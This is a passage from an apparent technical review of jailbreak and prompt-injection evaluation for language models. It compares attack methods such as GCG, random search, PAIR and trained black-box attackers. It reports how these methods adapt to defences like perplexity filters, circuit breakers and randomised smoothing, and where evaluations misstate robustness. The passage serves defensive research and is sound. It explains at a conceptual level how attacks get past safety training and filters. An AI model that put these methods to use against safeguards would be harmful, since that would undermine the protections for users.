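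### Comparing attacks under a fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG for longer and required every attack to produce text that could pass a simple filter. Without such a limit, a developer might dismiss a suffix of random-looking tokens as something a filter would catch. Their filter counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times a occurs. For each window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the filter computes the perplexity

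PPL = ( 1/P₁ · 1/P₂ · … · 1/P₇ )^(1/7)

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs. (Adding 1 to each count keeps unseen pairs from making the perplexity infinite.) The filter rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of windows of natural text satisfy. One rare pair can get through if the pairs around it are common.

The filter blocked nearly all prompts from the ordinary versions of GCG and random search. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to propose only text that passes the filter. For GCG, they restricted replacement tokens to those that keep the suffix within the limit. They tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench behaviours and gave every model the cautious system prompt written for Llama 2.

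| Success rate within the fluency limit | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | 63% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 80% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B | 14% | 45% | 15% | 1% | 8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 60% | 95% | 55% | 32% | 17% |
| Mean of ten models | 24% | 82% | 19% | 10% | 13% |

Random search had the highest success rate on every model. It places the request in a handwritten template, adds a suffix, and swaps tokens at random, keeping a swap when the loss falls. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, which makes it a grey-box attack. On 50 behaviours against Llama-2-7B, its median run with the filter took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about a seventh as many as a standard GCG run.

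Random search's advantage over GCG in this comparison comes from its template, which GCG lacks, rather than from random swaps being better than gradient-guided ones. In the *Functional Homotopy* experiments, where both methods changed a plain suffix, the gradient helped on Llama-2. A fair test of the gradient would give both methods the same template.

GCG beat PAIR here, by 24% to 13% on average, which reverses the order in *Risk Under Pressure*. GCG had many more steps, and the judge compared each answer with the original behaviour, so PAIR couldn't gain by changing the question. The models and the system prompt also differ, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The budgets aren't strictly equal in this study either, because each attack has its own stopping rule.

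The fluency limit lowered the success rate of GCG by 4 percentage points on average and that of random search by 7, so a filter this lenient offers little protection against attacks that adapt to it. A stricter filter protects more. When Boreiko and colleagues required only 95% of natural text to pass, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But even the lenient filter rejected 29% of HarmBench requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish. A developer with users in many languages could hardly use it as it stands, and so still has to worry about failures that depend on strange-looking text.

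### A trained black-box attacker

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained an attacker using nothing but the target's answers. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), starts from a language model that writes by filling in blanks and has it produce prompts of 32 tokens. Training repeats four steps over six cycles:

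1. The attacker writes prompts for a set of harmful behaviours.
2. The target answers each prompt, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1.
3. For each behaviour, the method pairs some of the highest-scoring prompts with the lowest-scoring ones.
4. The attacker learns to prefer the better prompt in each pair.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺) ) − log( π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻) ) ] )

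p⁺ is the better prompt and p⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability that the current attacker writes a given prompt, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the attacker may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the attacker becomes more likely to write p⁺ and less likely to write p⁻.

IHO computes gradients only through the attacker, so it works on a target whose weights are secret or a pipeline with non-differentiable steps. It also optimises the judge's score directly, whereas GCG optimises the probability that the target's response begins by agreeing to the request.

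Limbach and colleagues trained a separate IHO attacker for each target on 60 JailbreakBench behaviours and tested it on the other 40. Each attack got 512 answers per behaviour. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored above 0.8. Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier trained attacker.

| Success rate on 40 behaviours | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 65% | 57% | 78% | 90% |
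| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 85% | 60% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 40% | 72% | 68% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 12% | 12% | 17% | 72% |
| Model with latent adversarial training | 10% | 12% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| Model with CAT | 0% | 17% | 0% | 45% | 53% |

(Latent adversarial training uses attacks on hidden states, much as CAT uses attacks on embeddings.)

This time GCG ran for 500 steps, so early stopping cannot explain its results. It now performs about as well as PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B, where it did much worse after ten attempts. On the unprotected models as a group, GCG is competitive with every other attack except IHO. On the three models with extra defences, it finds almost no failures, while the trained attackers still find many.

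Attacks that sample the same number of answers can use very different amounts of compute. By Beyer and colleagues' figure, one GCG step takes as much compute as 92 short answers, so the 512 answers in Best-of-N take less than six steps' worth. PAIR must also write its prompts, which brings its total to roughly ten GCG steps. Excluding the judge's compute, PAIR matches GCG on Qwen2.5-7B with about a fiftieth of the compute, and Best-of-N beats GCG on Llama-3-8B with even less. The paper's own efficiency ranking hides this because it doesn't count the compute used by GCG's search once the search has finished. It also appears to overstate PAIR's compute 75-fold by multiplying it by a number of iterations that PAIR didn't run.

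The test budget of 512 answers also excludes the answers IHO uses in training. With 15,360 prompts per cycle and six cycles, training uses 1,536 answers for each of the 60 behaviours, three times the test budget. Running the attacker also takes a lot of compute, about 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs per prompt. By these figures, sampling for training and testing together takes about as much compute per training behaviour as 155 GCG steps, and updating the attacker adds to that. IHO may well use less compute than a full GCG run when many behaviours share the training, but not orders of magnitude less. Once trained, IHO needed 11 prompts to reach a 30% success rate, while GCG needed 56 and PAIR needed 416.

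IHO's lead may be exaggerated for two reasons. First, IHO is trained to get high scores from StrongREJECT, which also judges the test, so part of its gain may come from learning the judge's mistakes. On the model with circuit breakers, training raised the attacker's success rate from 25% to 72% according to StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% according to the HarmBench judge. A human check also lowered the scores but left IHO well ahead of the untrained attacker. Second, GCG's 512 answers come from the last ten or so steps of one search, so its prompts are nearly identical, while the other methods try 512 different prompts. Stopping GCG earlier and restarting it several times might find more failures with the same compute.

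IHO differs from GCG in its objective, its access and its reuse of training across behaviours, so the table doesn't show how much the target's gradients help. It does show that an attacker can beat the standard white-box attack without them. None of these comparisons includes the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose code is not public.

### Do suffixes transfer from a surrogate?

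If GCG's suffixes transferred reliably, an evaluator would need white-box access to only one model, the surrogate. Zou and colleagues reported a high transfer rate to GPT-3.5 in 2023, but their test allowed several suffixes per request.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more strictly on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes for each surrogate or group of surrogates, averaged the results, and subtracted the success rate of the plain request:

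ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

They set negative ΔASR values to zero. With the surrogate groups Zou and colleagues had used, some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference-based safety training. The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, which all had such training. Using safety-trained models as surrogates didn't help. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

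Some of these suffixes had little effect even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised its success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Two of three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 together obtained no harmful answers from either. Each suffix had to work for 25 requests at once, which is harder than finding a separate suffix for each request. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They found that GCG doesn't reliably produce transferable suffixes, but they don't claim that none exist.

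In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view, describing suffixes as often transferable and identifying three measurable properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer. One of these concerns the request before any suffix is added, so the choice of requests may explain some of the disagreement. An attacker who needs only one success can also try many suffixes and keep the one that works, whereas an evaluator wants a failed attack to be evidence that the model is robust.

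In *Risk Under Pressure*, suffixes generated on a surrogate model succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench behaviours and 6% of JailbreakBench behaviours. The success rate rose over the first few attempts and then levelled off. The paper gives the surrogate as Tulu 3 8B when describing the experiment but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. This affects how much compute the attack used, since a step on Tulu 3 8B takes 16 times as much. The paper also gives no success rate for plain requests to Qwen3-8B, so the 15% may include requests that the model would have answered without a suffix, which ΔASR would have excluded.

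In the Limbach and colleagues comparison, AmpleGCG, the generator trained on GCG's successful suffixes, succeeded on at most 25% of behaviours against Qwen2.5 and at most 2% against Llama-3-8B, even with 512 suffixes per behaviour. IHO transferred much better. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours against GLM-5.3-Flash, with 128 attempts per behaviour. GLM-5.3-Flash is a commercial model behind an API with its own content filter. An attacker trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself reached 85%. Transfer was weaker when the surrogate was much easier or harder to attack than the target. For a hosted model, a black-box attacker trained on a similar open model currently looks more useful than a suffix from a gradient search.

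### What each kind of access finds

White-box and grey-box searches find strings that people and attacker models would be unlikely to write. GCG exposed the weakness in SafeRL this way, and this may also be why random search succeeded on 80% of behaviours against Llama-3-8B, compared with 3% for PAIR. Repeating the plain request can also miss such failures, as it did on the "deeply aligned" version of Llama 2.

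Black-box attacks find failures that depend on the meaning of a prompt. In the IHO comparison, a model with CAT resisted GCG on all 40 behaviours, but PAIR succeeded on 17% and Jailbreak-R1 on 45%. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, so a defence that recognises the request can stop it. No suffix can reproduce the effect of thoroughly rewording the request.

Only black-box attacks can test a complete product the way users encounter it. When Limbach and colleagues added a separate detector that replaced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers with a fixed refusal, the white-box attack GCG could no longer run on the whole system. Running it on the model alone would not have measured the detector's effect. IHO and PAIR could still run, and the detector cut IHO's success rate from 97% to 65% of behaviours and PAIR's from 85% to 23%.

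White-box access can also reveal a weakness before anyone has a prompt that exploits it. In 2024, embedding-space attacks succeeded on every request against models defended with circuit breakers. In the 2026 comparison, GCG still found no failures on such a model, while IHO found failures on 72% of behaviours. An evaluator who relied on GCG alone would have called the defence robust, although the embedding-space attacks, which need much less compute, had already given reason to doubt it.

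## When does an attack's result misstate a model's robustness?

An attack success rate can make a model look more or less robust than it is. The model looks too robust when a weak or badly aimed search misses failures that exist, as GCG did on the model with circuit breakers. This error can be very large. On several defences, attack success rose from near zero to over 90% when other researchers tested them again. A lenient judge or a faulty test has the opposite effect, because it counts failures that never happened or that no user could cause.

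### Gradient obstruction

A defence obstructs the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that make the model fail. The rounding error that stopped PGD from working on overconfident image classifiers had this effect by accident. A language-model defence can obstruct the gradient by adding a step that has none, such as a filter that blocks a prompt or a program that rewrites it. Other defences change the prompt at random before it reaches the model, which makes the attacker's measurements noisy.

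Suppose a defence has a 25% chance of replacing each token with a random one. A 20-token suffix then reaches the model intact with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. GCG scores each of its 512 candidates under different random replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which may be lowest only because of the replacements drawn. Averaging each candidate's loss over 100 random draws would cut the noise by a factor of ten but take 100 times as much compute. A suffix that works despite the replacements may well exist, but an ordinary search is unlikely to find it. Searches that use only the loss, without the gradient, have the same problem.

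### Testing without adapting the attack

Evaluators also miss failures when they don't adapt the attack to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe two common shortcuts in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Some evaluators replay a fixed list of old attack prompts, and others run a general method such as GCG with little compute and without changing it to suit the defence.

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defence, they chose what they expected to work best from four kinds of attacker:

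- Gradient: standard GCG, which they ran on one defence.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and updates its weights to score higher. They ran it on four defences.
- Search: a language model keeps revising the best of its earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. They ran it on the other eight.
- Humans: more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

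For most of the defences, at least one attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers. Search had a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, compared with the 2% previously reported for a fixed set of attacks.

The results depend heavily on which model the defence protects. The table compares how a fixed attack template and the search perform against the undefended models and four of the prompt injection defences.

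| Attack success rate | Gemini-2.5 Pro, template | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it can't measure how much any defence helps that model. The search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini is well below 90% in every row. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise it, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting doesn't lower the success rate on Gemini-2.5 Pro, but it lowers the rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 percentage points, so calling Spotlighting "broken" on GPT-5 Mini is too strong.

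The gap between the template and the search reflects the number of tries as well as knowledge of the defence, since the template gets one try and the search gets hundreds. One experiment partly separates these effects. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with access only to the system's responses and 95% with a full description of the defence as well, so most of its success didn't depend on knowing how the defence worked.

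There is little evidence on whether gradient attacks are less reliable than attacks that work directly on text. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks unreliable and recommend text-based methods, but they ran both on only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt. Against RPO, the gradient attack GCG succeeded on 96% of HarmBench behaviours and reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. They didn't compare GCG with search or with human attackers.

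One comparison of search with humans covered 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded on each combination. This favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

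AI coding assistants can also adapt attacks. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, they read the code of three defences against prompt injection and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

A cleaner test of adaptation changes only what the attack optimises against. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* with I²-GCG, a modified I-GCG that adds a 20-token suffix. In one condition, they optimised the suffix on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. In the other, they optimised it through the whole defended system. The table gives the share of 50 AdvBench requests that Llama-3-8B still refused.

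| Defence | Suffix optimised without the defence | Suffix optimised through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Optimised protective prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random token masking | 100% | 80% |

The first four defences are deterministic, meaning they treat a given prompt the same way every time. An evaluator who reused suffixes from the undefended model would have judged all four nearly perfect. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, refusals under these defences also fell to between 0% and 2%.

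The zeros probably overstate the attack's effect, because Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The 2025 re-examination of GCG found that a similar rule gave an attack success rate about 30 percentage points higher than a model-based judge did on AdvBench. Even an error that large would explain less than half of the change in the table. Attacks are also harder without access to the defence, so a defence that fails this test may still stop many attackers who lack that access.

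Chen and colleagues removed or reversed one feature of the attack at a time to find out what made it work. These runs used the perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B, three random seeds and 100 steps.

| Version of the attack | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| I²-GCG, 100 steps | 88.0% |
| Optimises against the model without the filter | 8.0% |
| Allows tokens to differ between search and test | 9.3% |
| Starts every request from the same suffix | 36.0% |
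| Uses gradients to shortlist tokens | 42.7% |

A suffix that is split into different tokens when entered as text will usually fail, and an evaluator may credit the defence for that failure. Allowing this mismatch did almost as much harm as ignoring the filter.

I²-GCG uses no gradients. It chooses among candidate token swaps by their true loss, so it needs only grey-box access to the complete system. Restoring the gradient shortlist halved the average success rate, possibly because the model's gradient doesn't account for the filter, so the shortlist includes tokens that the filter blocks. However, the three seeds gave success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

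With 500 steps, the mean success rate rose from 88.0% to 99.3%, so a 100-step evaluation would have overstated the filter's robustness.

### Certificates for randomised defences

The two randomised defences kept refusal rates of 80% to 88% across the three models. A third, SmoothLLM, which changes characters at random, kept 62% to 68%. These figures are upper bounds on robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that true robustness should be low, because 20 added tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector. This argument isn't conclusive, because if the suffix really makes the request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, the answer will be harmless too.

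A certificate gives a proven bound from the other side. Chen and colleagues certify detectors that label a request as harmful or harmless, using a technique called randomised smoothing. The smoothed detector doesn't check the request x once. It checks many copies, masking each token in each copy with probability β, and computes the share of copies that it flags:

g(x) = average of f(z), over random maskings z of x

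Here f(z) is 1 if the ordinary detector flags the masked copy z and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed detector flags the request if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

Now suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens to turn x into x̃. With probability βᵈ, the masking hides all the replaced tokens, and the copy looks exactly like a copy of the original. The certificate assumes the worst about every other copy, namely that the detector flags the original version and misses the altered one. This gives

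g(x̃) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

Suppose β = 0.1 and the detector flags 99.9% of the masked copies of a request. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the detector still flags at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009 of the copies. If the attacker replaces three, this lower bound falls to 0.999 − 0.999 = 0. With the paper's threshold, τ = 0.000046, detection is therefore guaranteed for any two replacements but not for three. The largest number of replacements the guarantee covers, here two, is called the certified radius.

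The second kind of smoothing replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same g(x), its radius is at least as large as with masking, provided that β isn't extremely close to 1. The two radii become equal as the vocabulary grows, and the two methods give similar results in practice.

For replacements anywhere in an AdvBench request, the best average radius was 2.02 tokens, with GPT-4o as the detector. Chen and colleagues marked the tokens that carried the harmful meaning in each request and estimated that even a perfect detector would average only 2.12, because changing more tokens than that could make the request harmless.

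They also tested a setting closer to a suffix attack, in which they kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added padding at the end, and masked everything after the fixed part with β = 0.25. Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. By the formula, the radius with masking can't exceed 7 at these settings, however good the detector is, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold. A higher β raises the limit but also hides more of what the detector needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

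The low threshold makes these radii possible. At τ = 0.000046, the system flags a message if about one in 22,000 of its masked copies looks harmful, so applying the rule reliably would require checking tens of thousands of copies of each message. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing ordinary prompts, but they don't independently estimate how many harmless messages it would block. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius for replacements anywhere in the request fell to zero. This follows from the formula, because a single replaced token remains visible in 90% of copies when β is 0.1.

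The attacks use 20-token suffixes, far beyond a radius of 7, where the certificate guarantees nothing. For random masking on Llama-3-8B, the lower bound at that length is therefore 0%, while the upper bound from the attacks is 80%. The two bounds also apply to slightly different things, because the certificate covers a detector's decision and the attack figure counts refusals by a whole system. The certificate covers only replaced tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

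### Help from training checkpoints

Developers can find failures that outsiders would struggle to find, because they have the checkpoints saved during training. Some defences against prompt injection, such as Meta-SecAlign, consist of extra training. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) uses the checkpoints from this training as intermediate targets when building an attack on the finished model. This raised the success rate of GCG and BEAST against recent defences from near zero to as high as 96%.

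The functional homotopy method works on the same principle, but it has to fine-tune a finished model to produce weaker copies. A developer already has the checkpoints, so using them requires no extra training.

Outside attackers don't have these checkpoints, but an attack string found with them works on the finished model no matter who uses it, so the weakness is real. Yang and colleagues also report that realistic attackers can exploit the weaknesses they found. The audit shows that the near-zero rates came from a failure of the search, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to find a particular string without the checkpoints. If the developer releases the weights, attackers can also create their own less robust copies by fine-tuning.

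### Choosing what the attack optimises

Most white-box attacks try to make the model begin with a fixed sentence that agrees to the request. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't always produce a harmful answer. In one example, GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continued with a harmless answer.

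How this distorts the result depends on the judge. A rule that looks for refusal phrases may count the answer as a success, which makes the model look too weak. A judge that reads the whole answer will count it as a failure, and the model may look too robust, because the search used its compute on the wrong goal and a different suffix might have worked. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, rigid targets also make a model seem more robust than it is if it naturally agrees in other words, because it is harder to push towards the standard opening.

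Geisler and colleagues instead optimise the judge's score directly. If R(y) is the score for an answer y, and the model answers a prompt x̃ at random according to its probabilities, the attack looks for the prompt that solves

max E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from p( y | x̃ )

If the score equals the probability that an answer is harmful, this average is the probability of getting a harmful answer from the prompt. The difficulty is that sampling an answer and judging it have no useful gradient. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, avoids this with the identity

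∇E[ R(y) ] = E[ R(y) · ∇log p( y | x̃ ) ]

The right-hand side needs only the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which an ordinary backward pass provides. The judge's score enters as a plain number, so the judge can be any program. With K sampled answers, the attack estimates the gradient as

Σ ( Rᵢ − average score of the other answers ) · ∇log p( yᵢ | x̃ )

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The harmful answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. The search therefore makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely. If all four answers were harmless, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction. To prevent this, Geisler and colleagues calculate the average as if there were one more answer with a score of 0.1. All four weights then become slightly negative, and the search moves away from all four answers.

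At the start of an attack on a well-trained model, random answers are almost never harmful. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four chosen answers at each step:

1. A starting answer, which can be the usual agreeable opening or an answer from an earlier successful attack.
2. One random answer.
3. The answer that the model gives when it always picks its most likely token.
4. The most likely harmful answer that the model has produced so far, if there is one.

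The usual objective is the special case in which the attack uses only the fixed opening and gives it a score of 1.

The new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on HarmBench's standard behaviours for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, it raised the rate from 2% to 50%, so much of GCG's failure against that defence came from its original objective rather than its search. The new objective also improved PGD.

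These gains took more compute. Geisler and colleagues kept the attacks' other settings the same, but scoring each GCG candidate now requires computing the loss on up to four answers of up to 128 tokens each. If the request and suffix take 80 tokens and the usual target takes 20, scoring a candidate covers up to 832 tokens instead of 100, so a step takes up to about eight times as much compute. The extra compute hardly matters against circuit breakers, because the standard target almost never worked there. On the other models, part of the gain might disappear if standard GCG had the same compute.

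An attack that optimises a judge's score, such as IHO, may learn the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar problem with a different score. Their reinforcement-learning attacker learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which produced a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked all their reported successes by hand.

### Judge error

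A judge's mistakes affect the result most when few attacks really work. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

measured = s · t + f · (1 − t)

Suppose a judge labels 90% of successful attacks (s) and 10% of failed attacks (f) as successes. If attacks on a weak model succeed 60% of the time, the measured rate is 58%, close to the true rate. If attacks on a strong model succeed 5% of the time, the measured rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

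In a human study of IHO, a trained black-box attacker, Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 213%, to about three times the rate that people found.

A judge's errors may also favour some models over others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compares two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied considerably even among four variants of the same Mistral 7B model. A defence can change a model's style of answering, and a judge may misclassify answers in an unfamiliar style. The paper cites earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged more answers as harmful from models with circuit breakers than from ordinary ones, which would make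 the defence look worse than it is.

The paper recommends reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. A check of that size can catch a large bias but not a small one. If a reader finds 10 mistakes in 100 answers, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

### Requests, templates and tokens

With a small test set, the measured success rate can be too high or too low by chance. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Many papers use only 40, 50 or 100 requests. That is enough to detect a change from 2% to 50%, but not to rank two attacks that are a few points apart. The interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled. Because the common test sets are mostly short English requests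 with similar wording, the results may not hold for long conversations or other languages.

Some errors in an attack's code are hard to notice and can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Many models give a high probability to a whitespace token at a certain place before the answer. If the attack's target leaves that token out, the search has to steer the model away from a very likely output. This mistake cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2 by 28% in the paper's test. It often doesn't show in the printed answer because converting tokens to text removes the extra space. An attack can also make a model look too weak by using special tokens that ordinary users usually can't enter, such as those that mark the end of a user's message. The paper found that even nanoGCG and the HarmBench code often fail to exclude all of these tokens.

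The choice between reasonable setups also changes an attack's result. The paper ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several such setups and counted an attack as successful if any step of the search produced a harmful answer. The chat template is the fixed text that a program puts around each message.

| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
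| Hugging Face's | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | nanoGCG's | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. With 100 requests per setup, a gap between 77% and 85% would not be statistically significant if the runs were independent. The drop to 47% without a system message is too large to dismiss as chance. Two papers that attack the same model with the same algorithm could therefore report results 30 percentage points apart because one left out the system message.

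## What keeps white-box evaluation from being routine?

A standard GCG suite takes a developer very little compute compared with training the model, so compute alone doesn't explain why such tests aren't routine. Long reasoning, separate filters and external tools make gradients harder to compute or less useful, and outside evaluators often have no access to gradients.

### The cost of a full test suite

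A standard GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so 200 behaviours take 7.2 × 10¹⁹. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, one GPU would need an estimated 50 hours. Real runs have been slower. *SmoothLLM* reported two hours per prompt, and at that rate 200 behaviours would take 400 GPU-hours.

Compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The next table scales up the 50-hour figure, assuming that each defence needs its own search.

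| GPU-hours (arithmetic) | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 behaviours, one seed | 50 | 500 | 2,900 |
| Five seeds | 250 | 2,500 | 14,000 |
| Five seeds, four defences | 1,000 | 10,000 | 57,000 |
| The same at 20 training checkpoints | 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.1 million |

Whether these numbers are large depends on the evaluator's compute budget. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOPs per token, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. The 200 GCG runs take about 10¹⁰ · N FLOPs, as much as training the same model on 1.7 billion more tokens. If the developer pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, one suite adds about 0.01% to that compute, whatever the model's size. The evaluation in the last row of the table adds nearly 5%, which a developer would notice. The developer could use a proxy that needs less compute to choose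 a few checkpoints for the full search.

The cost matters much more to universities and small institutes. In image classification, outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks. Schwinn and colleagues doubted in early 2025 that this would happen again with language models, because the models are expensive to run, the attacks are inefficient, and adapting them takes a lot of human work. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences later that year, so Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic about outside testing in general. But the retest used a gradient attack on only one of the 12, so they may still be right about white-box tests.

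### Memory at frontier scale

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 GB, which fills ten GPUs with 80 GB each. The backward pass needs additional memory, but less than training does, because an attack needs gradients only for the input. A developer that has trained a model therefore already has enough hardware to attack it.

The extra memory depends mostly on the length of the input. An evaluator can save one hidden state per layer for each token and recompute everything else during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation. If the model has 120 layers and each hidden state holds 16,000 numbers, the saved states take 3.8 MB per token, or 0.4 GB for a prompt of 100 tokens and 384 GB for a document of 100,000 tokens.

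Long prompts also make it harder to score candidates efficiently. All 512 candidates in a GCG step share the text before the suffix, so the model could process that text once and cache the results, but standard software copies the cache for every candidate. On Llama-2-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so 512 copies for a 1,000-token system prompt would take up 268 GB. The evaluator then has to use smaller batches or write code that shares one copy.

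### Reasoning before the answer

The usual attack makes the model's first words agree to the request. A reasoning model first writes a long text in which it works through the problem, and the answer depends on that text. The probability of a given answer to a prompt x is

p( answer | x ) = Σ p( r | x ) · p( answer | x, r ), summed over all reasoning texts r

There are far too many possible reasoning texts to add up, so the attacker has to work with a few samples.

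OpenAI researchers tried this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They gave the models maths problems with a passage that the models had orders to ignore, and attacked the embeddings in that passage. The aim was a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. The attack had three steps:

1. Sample the model's reasoning on a set of training problems.
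2. Use gradient descent to find embedding vectors that make the sampled reasoning, followed by the wrong answer, more likely.
3. Insert the same vectors into new problems and let the model write its own reasoning.

In nearly all tasks, the attack succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. The vectors sometimes grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and a few such vectors were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. The researchers therefore also tested the attack with a cap on the vectors' length, but the cap made the optimisation harder, and they were less confident that they had found the strongest capped attack.

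Longer reasoning may have helped because the models had more chances to recover from the attack. Or the attack may have weakened, because vectors fitted to sampled reasoning have less control over a long text that the model writes afresh. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) provides indirect evidence that length alone isn't responsible. It added different amounts of text to the model's input, attacked images with PGD, and counted the steps the attack needed to succeed. Text that helped the model follow an instruction to resist the attack made the attack considerably harder. Random tokens helped much less, and adding more of them didn't always help. However, the experimenters supplied this text, whereas a reasoning model writes its own.

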